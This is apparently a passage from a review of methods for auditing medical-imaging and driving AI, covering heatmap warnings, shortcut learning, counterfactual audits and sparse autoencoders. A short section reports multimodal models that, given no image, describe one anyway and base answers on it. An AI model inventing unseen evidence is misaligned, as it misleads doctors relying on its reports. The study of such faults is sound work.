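The team first checked whether Grad-CAM's maps highlighted the right area. On 520 findings at Stanford that radiologists had located, the map's highest point fell inside the marked area 57.5% of the time for the DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer. When radiologists were asked to mark the most typical point, it fell inside 88.8% of the time. The rate varied greatly with the finding. For the DenseNet, it was 96.4% for enlarged hearts at NIH, which are large targets, but 5.3% for thickening of the lung's lining in Hanoi. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* reports an earlier comparison of seven kinds of map on Stanford X-rays, in which Grad-CAM located disease best but all seven did less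 well than radiologists.

Hit rates are no use as a warning, because calculating them requires a radiologist's mark. Chapagai and colleagues therefore used a score that needs only the X-ray and the map. Software outlines the chest region, R, around the lungs and heart, and the enrichment score is

E = (share of the map's total importance that lies in R) / (share of the image that R covers)

If the chest fills half the image and contains 80% of the importance, E is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. If the importance were spread evenly across the image, E would be 1. Dividing by area matters because hospitals frame the chest differently. With the same 80% in a chest that fills two thirds of the image, E would be 1.2.

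The rival warning was the decision margin, which is the distance between the model's output p and its threshold t on a logarithmic scale:

m = ln[p/(1 − p)] − ln[t/(1 − t)]

A larger margin means a more confident report. With a threshold of 0.3, an output of 0.35 has a margin of 0.23 and an output of 0.6 has a margin of 1.25.

The team used AUROC to measure how well each score ranked correct reports above wrong ones. They also combined the margin with a second sign of confidence, the similarity between the model's outputs for the X-ray and its mirror image. They tuned this combination with and without Grad-CAM's enrichment score on half of the NIH test patients, then tested both versions on the other half. The table shows Chapagai and colleagues' results for reported findings.

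| Model and site | Margin alone | Enrichment alone | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

Enrichment alone was close to guessing everywhere except for the DenseNet in Hanoi, and even there the margin did better. The gain from adding enrichment to confidence was at most 0.005. The data rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site, after allowing for sampling error.

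Low confidence was also a modest warning of error. If a hospital in Hanoi had kept only the half of the DenseNet's reports with the largest margins, the share of wrong reports would have fallen from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment would have lowered it to 50.3%. At NIH, selecting by enrichment would have raised it slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

How the DenseNet computes its score helps explain why its maps are so uninformative. It averages each channel over the grid and adds up the weighted averages. In the four-cell example above, the cells of the full sum add up to 8 − 4 = 4, and in this type of network that total is exactly the score, apart from a constant. The full map, before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, is therefore the score spread over the image. The only information it adds to the score is the location of the evidence, which is usually in the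 chest for both confident false reports and correct ones. The transformer's maps did no better, although it has no such averaging step.

### Why the relation reversed in Hanoi

At NIH, among reports with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the tuned combination gave enrichment a small negative weight, −0.071. In Hanoi, more concentrated maps were more often right, and a combination refitted there gave enrichment a weight of +0.348. Raising enrichment by one standard deviation multiplies the estimated odds that a report is correct by e^−0.071 = 0.93 with the NIH weight and by e^0.348 = 1.42 with the Hanoi weight. The NIH combination therefore lowered the estimated odds for reports with more concentrated maps, although such reports were more often right in Hanoi.

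Results with LIME and SHAP changed in the same direction, so the reversal is not specific to Grad-CAM. On samples of up to 500 X-rays per site, the AUROC of the DenseNet's enrichment rose from 0.496 at NIH to 0.600 in Hanoi with LIME, and from 0.454 to 0.556 with SHAP.

The apparent link between concentrated heatmaps and correct reports probably comes from the mix of findings. Some findings have more concentrated maps than others, and if those findings are also reported correctly more often, concentrated maps will seem to indicate correct reports. Within a single finding, enrichment predicted correctness little better than guessing at both sites, with a typical AUROC of 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

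Suppose a model reports 100 enlarged hearts, all with concentrated maps, and 100 cases of infiltration (hazy patches in the lung), all with diffuse maps. At the first hospital, 30 of the heart reports and 50 of the infiltration reports are right. Enrichment then has an AUROC of 0.40 for identifying correct reports, so concentrated maps appear to be a bad sign. At the second hospital, 60 of the heart reports and 20 of the infiltration reports are right, and the AUROC is 0.71. The map doesn't help to separate right from wrong heart reports at either hospital, because all the heart reports have concentrated maps.

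The data contain a shift of this kind. The DenseNet's maps had a median enrichment of about 1.94 for enlarged hearts at both sites, compared with 1.44 for infiltration at NIH and 1.33 in Hanoi. Infiltration was seven times as common as an enlarged heart at NIH, but in Hanoi an enlarged heart was five times as common as infiltration. Radiologists found infiltration on only 58 of the 3,000 Hanoi X-rays, but the DenseNet reported it on 195, so at least 137 of its reports were wrong.

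These two findings alone may not explain the whole reversal, and Chapagai and colleagues are cautious about its cause. The NIH labels came from software that searched written reports, so some of the NIH reports counted as wrong probably describe real disease that the labels omit. Panels of five radiologists labelled the Hanoi images. The X-ray technique also differed. The beam passed from back to front for all the Hanoi images, but from front to back for almost two in five NIH test images.

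### Where maps did help

Chapagai and colleagues refitted the combinations at each site using local labels, from which a hospital could learn which way the relation runs. Enrichment still did not improve the detection of wrong reports. In Hanoi, the DenseNet's gain was 0.009, with an error margin that included zero.

Results differed for missed findings, where the task is to tell whether the model should have reported a finding when it reported none. Refitting with enrichment raised AUROC at Stanford by 0.030 for the DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer, and in Hanoi by 0.024 for the DenseNet, with error margins that exclude zero for all three gains. In many missed findings, the DenseNet seems to have picked up concentrated evidence in the chest, but not enough to reach the threshold. The margin already captures much of this, with an AUROC of 0.842 for the DenseNet in Hanoi. It was weakest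 for the transformer at Stanford, at 0.585, where enrichment helped most.

These gains come from analyses that the team added after seeing the main results. They also depend on labelled local cases, which might be more useful for resetting the thresholds. With its NIH threshold, the DenseNet detected under 1% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at Stanford, although its scores still separated patients with and without oedema well (AUROC 0.83).

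A mammography study gives stronger evidence that a heatmap can indicate a wrong diagnosis. *LENS* describes a network that produces its own map of suspicious areas. It reports that, on 193 mammograms, the map's highest point fell inside a radiologist's box for 86.5% of correct predictions but only 36.5% of incorrect ones. A misplaced peak was therefore a strong sign of error, but only to someone who knew where the lesion was. Every image had at least one marked finding, so the result does not cover false alarms in breasts with nothing to mark. The maps' coverage of the marked areas differed little between correct and incorrect predictions, at 84.6% and 79.2%.

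A radiologist might notice a misplaced peak without a box, but Chapagai and colleagues did not test this with readers. In an experiment with everyday photographs, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) found that people recognised 60.8% of a model's wrong answers when shown its confidence, 59.4% when shown a Grad-CAM map, and 63.3% when shown similar training images.

### How far the result reaches

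The limit of 0.011 applies only to one summary of one kind of map on chest X-rays. The team also used LIME and SHAP, but only on samples and only to test enrichment by itself. Enrichment is also crude, because a map centred on the left lung scores as well as one centred on the right, even if the disease is only on the right. A finer measure might do better, although Chapagai and colleagues cite a study by Ademola and Bodhani that combined explanation quality with confidence within one dataset and found only marginal gains.

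Disagreement between methods might also serve as a warning, but the study did not test this. For the transformer, Grad-CAM's enrichment scores correlated only weakly (0.08 to 0.22) with those from LIME and SHAP. The study also did not try heatmap methods designed for transformers.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes another proposal, attribution-based confidence, which uses importance scores without displaying a heatmap. The method uses the scores to generate random variations of an input, then counts how often the model's answer stays the same. It could apply to images from a car's camera as well as to X-rays. It would miss an error if the model gave the same wrong answer to every variation of an unfamiliar input, so the guide recommends a separate check on whether conditions are familiar.

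A radiologist might more readily dispute an explanation that names a concept, such as "fluid around the lung", than one that shows a coloured patch, but the concept must also accurately reflect how the model works. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) audited concept explanations of retinal photographs by altering regions of the image and measuring how each concept's score changed. Reliability varied with the concept and with the model that supplied it. A model that outlines structures located concepts better, while one that handles images and text responded more faithfully to changes in blood vessels. The audit did not test whether concept explanations are a better warning of a wrong diagnosis than the model's confidence.

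Heatmaps may also be more useful across many cases than for one patient, for instance when auditors search a dataset for shortcuts. In the cross-hospital study, the DenseNet's maps became less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi. A hospital could monitor such changes without labels, but it would have to track each finding separately, because the DenseNet's overall median hardly changed at either site. The transformer's maps became more concentrated on the chest for some findings and less for others, so a change in the maps would be a reason to check the model's accuracy on local cases, but it would not show how accurate the model is.

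## How are hidden weaknesses found in medical AI?

Researchers look for hidden weaknesses in medical AI either by studying what a model relies on across many images or by constructing cases meant to make it fail. Both methods can expose faults in models that score well on average.

### Models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave an early warning of hidden weaknesses in medical AI in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The team trained a network on images from Mount Sinai and NIH. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but 0.805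 on Mount Sinai's images alone, 0.733 on NIH's alone and 0.815 on Indiana's.

The combined AUROC was higher than either hospital's alone because a model could separate most X-rays with pneumonia from those without it by telling the hospitals apart. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. Suppose a rule ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. If a random X-ray with pneumonia is paired with a random one without it, the rule ranks the pneumonia case higher 73% of the time (0.91 × 0.80). In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital and tie. Ties count half, so the AUROC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861 for such a rule on their test images.

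The team trained another network to identify the hospital each image came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. But on average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would not have solved the problem. A further network told apart images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. The team later discovered that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

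To test whether the pneumonia network used the hospital as a shortcut, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. In every set, 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, but the rate at each hospital varied between sets. When the two rates were equal, the AUROC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana. The rise is strong evidence of a shortcut. The fall is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the error margins overlap.

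### Shortcuts to COVID-19

In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee found a more extreme version of the problem in models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The study is a chapter of DeGrave's 2024 thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*. Several developers had taken their COVID-19 images from one collection and the rest from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. The researchers rebuilt such a dataset from 408 images, many cropped from journal articles, and 112,120 NIH X-rays. A network trained on it had an AUROC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on images from other hospitals. A network trained on a second dataset, drawn from hospitals in a single region, did no better, with an AUROC of 0.995 on images from that dataset and 0.70 on images from elsewhere.

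The team then looked for the cause. Heatmaps highlighted the left and right markers, the corners of the image and the area of the diaphragm. A generative model trained to make positive X-rays look negative and negative ones look positive changed the lungs, but also the markers and the brightness of the borders. The team also edited X-rays by hand. Giving one negative X-ray the marker from a positive one raised the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to almost 50% (from −13.86 to −0.01 in log-odds). Almost none of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Tests on a random sample of other X-rays confirmed that the network used the markers.

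Earlier developers had also checked their models with heatmaps and reported no shortcuts, but they published only one to three maps each. Testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. In both of DeGrave and colleagues' datasets, for example, men were more likely than women to have COVID-19, and the network could learn to recognise a patient's sex from the images in either dataset. A model that used sex as a clue would have kept part of its score at the new hospital. DeGrave told CLP Magazine that doctors had probably used such models rarely or not at all, although several hospitals had installed at least one of them, COVID-Net.

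### Asking dermatologists what changed

Heatmaps are poorly suited to revealing shortcuts such as a colour cast, so DeGrave and colleagues audited five skin cancer classifiers with counterfactual images, which dermatologists then described. The classifiers were meant to tell melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. They included two smartphone apps (Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection), two academic models (DeepDerm and ModelDerm) and a copy of a competition winner (labelled SIIM-ISIC in the study).

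1. For each classifier, the team trained a generative model to redraw a photograph so that the classifier's output changed. The new image had to look realistic and stay close to the original. The team modified an existing method so that the generator would leave alone anything that did not affect the output.
2. The generator made two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. Comparing the two versions with each other protects against misreading a change that the generator makes to every image.
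3. The team discarded pairs that did not fall on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold or that had visible defects.
4. Two dermatologists independently examined the remaining pairs, blinded and in random order. They chose the version that looked more like melanoma, then described every difference in their own words.
5. The team counted how often each difference appeared and in which version. It assigned a direction only if the feature was stronger in one version at least twice as often as in the other.

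The team repeated this for a set of 20,260 images taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of skin) and a set of 889 ordinary photographs. The dermatologists examined thousands of altered images in all.

For every classifier, the most common difference was the lesion's darkness. Darker lesions usually counted as more malignant, as they do for dermatologists. The classifiers also responded to other recognised signs, such as several colours in one lesion. ModelDerm, however, treated darker lesions as more benign in dermatoscope images. Its developers had trained it only on ordinary photographs, so dermatoscope images were out-of-distribution. ModelDerm agreed with the dermatologists about which version of these images looked malignant less often than chance would predict.

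The classifiers also relied on the skin around the lesion. Hair usually made their outputs more benign in dermatoscope images but sometimes made them more malignant in ordinary photographs. Brown spots on the surrounding skin, which may reflect sun damage, made some classifiers' outputs more malignant and others' more benign. A pink tint over the whole image had similarly mixed effects. Software can change a tint without changing anything else, so the team tested this finding directly by shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images and running the classifiers again. As the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested, pinker images made DeepDerm's outputs more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, so a different lamp or camera setting could change a diagnosis.

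In ordinary photographs, the second most common difference was darker surrounding skin, which always counted as a sign of malignancy. Sometimes only the edge of the lesion or an area in shadow was darker, and sometimes all the skin was. A classifier could be responding to the patient's skin colour, to poor lighting or to both. The team tried to separate these explanations by changing the brightness of images, but the results depended on how it did so.

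The counterfactuals also help to explain individual errors. Scanoma classified one harmless lesion as malignant because of its dark colour and irregular network of pigment. The dermatologists on the team said they would have removed a sample for the same reason, so a careful doctor might have made the same mistake. Scanoma classified another harmless lesion as malignant partly because the surrounding skin lacked a visible pattern of fine lines. That is not a recognised sign of melanoma, so this error exposes a rule the system should not be using.

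The method depends on both the generator and the experts. The generator is less likely to alter the size of a lesion, so the audit could miss a classifier that relied on size. It may also miss features that rarely appear in the photographs, such as stitches, and patterns that dermatologists have no word for. The two dermatologists usually agreed on the direction of an effect but not on how often it occurred, so the counts give only a rough idea of its importance. Other teams have tried to make the images more dependable. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes altered retinal images that experts judged realistic. In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, altering tissue slides shifted the outputs of three independently built classifiers in the intended direction. This agreement makes it less likely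 that an edit works only because of a quirk in one model, although all three could share a shortcut.

### Shortcuts that people cannot see

Networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, a task that clinicians generally cannot do reliably. If one sex has a disease more often in the training data, a network can use sex as a shortcut, and an expert looking at the images may see nothing wrong. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, developed a method called OSCAR for such cases. It compares three networks:

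- the test network, which detects the disease and may use the shortcut
- a baseline network, trained for the same task on data in which the disease is about equally common in men and women
- a sex network, trained on the balanced data to recognise sex.

OSCAR makes a heatmap from each network for every test image, divides the map into regions and ranks them by importance. The median rank of each region over all the images gives one overall ranking per network. If the test network ranks the regions in much the same order as the sex network, it may be using the same evidence. But the two could also agree because both look at the lungs, so OSCAR removes the similarity that the baseline accounts for. The result is a partial correlation:

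ρ = (r₁ − r₂r₃) / √[(1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²)]

Here r₁ is the correlation between the rankings of the test and sex networks, r₂ that between the test and baseline networks, and r₃ that between the sex and baseline networks. Suppose r₂ is 0.5 and r₃ is 0.4. The baseline alone would then account for a correlation of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 between the other two. If r₁ is 0.2, ρ is 0 and there is no sign of a shortcut. If r₁ is 0.8, ρ is about 0.76.

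Achara and colleagues tested the method on shortcuts they had planted. One set of chest X-rays contained 4,975 images each of women with fluid around the lung and men without it, but only 25 each of women without it and men with it. One network trained on this set was right only about 26% of the time on its worst combination of sex and diagnosis. Its partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92, depending on how they divided the images. For a second type of network, it was 0.76 to 0.80. On brain scans with a similar link between sex and Alzheimer's disease, it was 0.89. As they added counterexamples to the X-ray training data, the correlation fell towards zero.

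A simpler audit, checking whether sex can be read from the test network's internal activity, was uninformative. For one type of network, the AUROC for reading sex was 0.924 with the strongest shortcut and 0.909 with balanced data. Both networks contained information about sex, but only the first seems to have relied on it heavily.

OSCAR still requires someone to suspect the shortcut. To look for a shortcut based on sex, an auditor needs a record of each patient's sex. To find one based on scanner brand, the auditor would have to train a network to recognise brands. The method also needs suitable training data, roughly aligned images and heatmaps that are faithful to the networks. The planted imbalance was extreme, at 199 to 1, so the results do not measure how well the method detects a weak shortcut in ordinary hospital data. On chest X-rays, the regions responsible were spread widely over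 the image, which left little for a radiologist to inspect.

### An audit as a procedure

The methods described so far focus on the model, but a hospital also needs to know which errors would do the most harm. In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) adapted an engineering procedure in which a team lists possible failures before they occur. They intended it for hospitals as well as developers and illustrated it with a model that detects hip fractures in emergency departments.

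1. The auditors define what the system is for, which patients it covers and what it should improve. They also name any outcome so serious that it must never happen.
2. They map the route from taking the X-ray to treating the patient and list what could go wrong at each step, including unusual inputs and patients who may differ from the rest.
3. They score each risk for severity and frequency and, where useful, for how easily staff would detect it. The combined score determines which risks need attention first.
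4. They collect the model, descriptions of its data and the results of earlier tests.
5. They test the system by reviewing its errors, comparing subgroups and altering inputs to provoke mistakes.
6. They decide what to do and when to repeat the audit. A developer can retrain the model, while a hospital can add human checks, restrict the system's use or stop using it.

The hip fracture audit scored severity from 1 (no harm to the patient) to 4 (possible injury or death) and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). If auditors multiply the two scores, a rare, potentially fatal error and a harmless one that happens several times a day both score 4, even though they are not equally serious. Liu and colleagues therefore warn against using the score to measure safety or to set a cut-off for acceptable risk.

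An audit of a medical AI system can count a correct output as an error if the system reached it for a bad reason, because the same reasoning is likely to fail later. Errors that recur under particular conditions are called a failure mode. Auditors look for failure modes by reading through false alarms and missed cases, noting what the cases have in common and anything surprising. In an audit of a hip fracture detection model, some of the missed fractures were extremely obvious. *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2022) reports that the model also detected a smaller share of fractures than expected at the threshold set in advance, which AUROC alone would not have revealed.

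Auditors first compare the model's performance across characteristics that most medical studies record, such as age, sex and ethnicity. They then add groups suggested by their map of the task and any they noticed while reading the errors. A comparison can mislead if the group is small, and testing many groups makes a false finding more likely. If a model is equally good for everyone and an auditor tests 20 independent groups at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Liu and colleagues therefore treat poor performance in a subgroup as a possible weakness to confirm on a larger sample.

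### Searching for groups nobody has listed

Hospital records don't label every group of images that a model might find difficult. For instance, a fracture may be hard to detect because it lies beside a metal implant, and the database may not mention implants. Software can search for such groups by taking the list of numbers that a layer of the network computes for each image, clustering images with similar lists, and calculating the error rate in each cluster. An expert then looks at the clusters with the highest error rates and tries to identify what their images have in common.

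In an invented example, a model misses 60 of 1,000 fractures, or 6%. Software divides the 1,000 images into 20 clusters of 50 and finds one in which the model misses 20, or 40%. A radiologist notices that most of the images in this cluster show an implant. The auditor can then collect new X-rays with implants to test whether the model misses more fractures when an implant is present.

The search will also turn up bad clusters by chance. If the true miss rate were 6% everywhere, one or two of the 20 clusters would still be expected to have six or more misses, at least twice the average. Twenty misses in one cluster would be far more than chance would be expected to produce, but seven might not be. The search can also overlook a real weakness, because it groups images by the features the network detects. If the network barely detects the implants, these images may be scattered over many clusters.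 Even when the search works, someone has to recognise the common feature before a hospital can warn its staff about it.

### Adding a disease to a healthy X-ray

Auditors can create difficult cases instead of waiting for them. In one experiment that DeGrave recounts, researchers drew on patients' skin with the violet ink that surgeons use and compared a skin cancer system's outputs before and after. The ink changed the outputs of the system, which was already approved for sale in Europe. A clinic could easily encounter the same situation, since surgeons often mark a lesion before removing it.

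*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents software that adds findings to patients' chest X-rays for testing, since researchers cannot add a lung tumour to a patient. It combines a generator trained on chest X-rays with a tool for modifying existing images. A user types a finding, such as "right upper lobe mass", and the software adds it while trying to preserve the patient's other anatomy. A radiologist and a radiology trainee each examined 400 of the edited images without knowing what the user had typed. They judged 745 of the 800 realistic. For six of the eight findings tested, the requested finding appeared in 89% to 99% of images. The team dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, because the software added them less reliably.

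Each set of test images contained one X-ray that a radiologist had reported as normal and six copies of it, each with a different finding added. If a model recognises each disease separately, adding a lung mass should have little effect on its score for a hernia. But in all four models tested, adding one finding changed the scores for the others. In ElixrB, scores for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 percentiles. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for all other findings by 20 to 58 percentiles. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models use general signs of illness as a shortcut for identifying particular diseases.

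Part of the effect may come from the editing. An unrequested enlarged heart appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for most of the other findings, and a model that reported it would have been right. Both ElixrB and Ark+ also tended to detect fluid in the lungs whatever the software had added. The models may be using a shortcut, or the software may leave traces that people cannot see. Passing a normal X-ray through the same software without adding anything would help to separate these explanations. The readers saw no real X-rays for comparison, so 93% may overstate how realistic the images are. A change in percentile shows that an image has moved up the ranking, but the model may still not report a disease.

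### Exam questions without the picture

Some newer models read text and images together, and developers often compare them on multiple-choice questions that combine a case history with a medical image. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six of these models by changing one part of a question at a time. They first removed the images from questions published by two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

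| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2 | 25.3 | 38.2 | 32.6 |

A good doctor could answer some of these questions from the case history, so a small drop is not necessarily a fault in the model. The JAMA results mainly show that the questions are a weak test of reading images. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Many consisted of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Guessing among five options would score 20%, but without the image GPT-5 and o3 each scored 37.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.1% and o4-mini 33.7%. The models may have memorised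 some of the questions, many of which are online, or learned which diagnoses tend to be correct. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it usually refused to answer, which would be the best response in a clinic. The prompt instructed the models to give only an option, which discouraged the others from refusing.

The team then changed the options on the same 175 questions:

- Reordering them lowered GPT-5's score without the image from 37.7% to 32.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 37.1% to 33.1% and o3's from 37.7% to 31.4%. With the image, GPT-5's score rose from 66.3% to 70.9%.
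- Replacing all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions lowered GPT-5's score without the image to 20.0%, the level of guessing. With the image, it rose to 90.9%.
- Replacing one wrong option with the word "Unknown" raised GPT-5's score by about 5 points. Ruling out one of five options would raise a guesser's score by the same amount, from 20% to 25%, so GPT-5 seems to have treated "Unknown" as an obviously wrong answer and not as a way to abstain.

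The reordering result is weaker than it looks because, after reordering, GPT-5 answered only 10 fewer questions correctly without the image and eight more with it. Gu and colleagues say that the gain may be due to chance. The drop could be too, although this is less likely because every model lost accuracy. The replacement result is much stronger and suggests that GPT-5 had been using the familiar set of options as a clue.

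In the last of these tests, the team replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that matched a wrong option, which then became the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. A model that didn't use the image would have kept its old answer and scored close to zero, so GPT-5 was using the image much of the time. Some of the new images may also have been harder to read than the originals.

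Newer models were still answering without the image in March 2026. *MIRAGE* (2026) divides a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. Across four leading models and six benchmarks, this ratio averaged 70% to 80%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end. By the same measure, GPT-5 scored 84% on the full set of NEJM questions and 57% on the 175 that required the image, where pure guessing would have given 30%. Models released later in 2026 may behave differently, but better scores on the ordinary benchmarks would not be evidence of that. Gu and colleagues found that newer models did only modestly better under stricter tests and remained sensitive to the changes those tests made.

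No doctor would deliberately ask a model to read a missing scan, so these scores do not estimate how often patients would receive a wrong diagnosis. But a file can fail to load, and *MIRAGE* found that models without an image may describe one anyway and base their reasoning on it. A doctor reading such a report would have no obvious reason to doubt it. Even when the image is present, a model's answer might not depend on it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) proposes looking for this fault in the model's internal activity. The method compares answers given with and without the image, labels those that seem not to depend on it, and tests whether the internal activity predicts the label. The label is only a proxy for whether the model used the image, because the answer may stay the same when the case history and the scan both point to the same disease.

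## What can be read from inside a driving model?

Older self-driving software works in stages, and engineers can inspect what each stage passes to the next. A perception stage turns sensor data into a list of objects, a prediction stage estimates where the objects will move, and a planning stage chooses a path around them. If the car drives towards a pedestrian, an engineer can find out which stage to repair by checking whether the list included the pedestrian, whether the predicted movement was right and whether the planner left enough room.

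An end-to-end driving model produces no such list, because one network goes from sensor data to a path. Motzkus and Bernhard point out that engineers lose the interfaces at which they used to test each module, so they work largely by guesswork, selecting new data, retraining and seeing whether the fault has gone. Some end-to-end models also output a map of occupied space or a forecast of traffic, but a model could mark the pedestrian on its map and still choose a path that ignores the mark. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to check these models, using the network's internal activity and the sentences that some newer models write about their own driving.

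### Fitting a sparse autoencoder to a planner

Gagvani and colleagues built a deliberately simple planner. It receives one image from the front camera, the car's motion over the past four seconds, and an instruction to go straight, left or right. The network combines these into a list of 384 numbers, which it uses to generate 50 candidate paths, each five seconds long. It then predicts each path's error and uses that prediction as a penalty score to choose among the paths.

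The team then trained a sparse autoencoder on 415,663 driving scenes to rebuild this list. The autoencoder first centres the list and scales it to unit length, giving x. It then calculates a raw value for each of 384 features, the same as the number of entries in the list, and keeps only the 24 largest values. Training reduces the squared error of the rebuilt list, and an extra loss term revives features that have stopped being active.

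The sparsity rule can make the autoencoder's reconstruction less accurate. For example, suppose that the features have the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), that a feature's raw value measures how well its pattern matches x, and that the autoencoder may keep only one feature. For x = (0.8, 0.6), the raw values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.96. The autoencoder keeps the third feature, which has the largest value, and rebuilds x as 0.96 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (0.58, 0.77). The squared error is 0.078. Keeping the first two features instead would have rebuilt x exactly, but with twice as many features to interpret.

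Motzkus and Bernhard named each feature in the usual way, from the scenes in which it was most active. They also grouped features that tend to be active together, and traced features back to the pixels in the camera image that activated them. In one scene, they linked two features to the car ahead and another to yellow road markings at left turns. The road-marking feature was highly active, but it counted against the chosen path straight ahead.

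The same inspection can show which inputs a model doesn't use. When Motzkus and Bernhard removed the rear camera's image from the input to a model called iPAD, the features didn't change. That result would be useful to an engineer who had assumed the model was using the rear camera to track traffic behind the car.

The names given to features often describe them only loosely, though. In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked features from three driving world models against labelled road scenes. These models predict how a scene will develop as well as what the car should do. For each kind of object, they chose the best-matching feature and measured its overlap with the object using F1, a score that reaches 1 only if the feature covers the whole object and nothing else. Their own method, which groups several patterns into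 one feature, averaged 0.67 for roads but only about 0.24 for cars, large vehicles and traffic lights. Software generated the reference labels, so labelling errors may explain some of the mismatch. The study also found that one autoencoder can rebuild the internal activity more accurately than another and still match the labelled objects less well, so a low reconstruction error does not guarantee meaningful features.

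### What the features represented

Gagvani and colleagues grouped features that were active in the same scenes, without using labels. The four resulting groups corresponded to slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. Assigning each of 106,360 validation scenes to its most active group recovered the intended route 98.3% of the time.

The planner receives the route instruction as an input, so that figure shows only that the instruction can still be read from inside the network. Accuracy was 99.8% for straight driving, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. For these to average 98.3%, between 78% and 89% of the scenes must have been straight driving, so always answering "straight" would have been right that often. The split between slow and fast driving is also unsurprising, since speed is another input.

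It is harder to tell how much of the internal activity comes from the camera. To find out, the team ran each of 9,000 images through the model with all three route instructions and two invented histories, in which the car was either stationary or moving steadily at about 21 km/h. They then calculated how much of the variation in the features came from each input.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
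| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Route instruction alone | 26.1% |
| Recent motion alone | 24.0% |
| Instruction and motion in combination | 16.9% |
| Image in combination with either or both | 18.5% |

The combination of two inputs counts as a separate contribution when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose a red light raises a feature by 3 when the car is moving and by 1 when it is stationary. The average rise of 2 is attributed to the image, and the difference between the two cases is attributed to the combination of image and motion.

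The image therefore contributed to about a third of the variation, and the other two thirds did not depend on it. This fits the earlier evidence that driving models can rely on their own motion as a shortcut, but it does not prove that this planner does. The shares depend on the values the team chose to compare, and a stationary car differs greatly from a moving one. Some pairings were also odd, such as an instruction to turn left on a road with no turning. The analysis measured variation in the features, which need not match variation in the path.

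### Changing the scene and changing the feature

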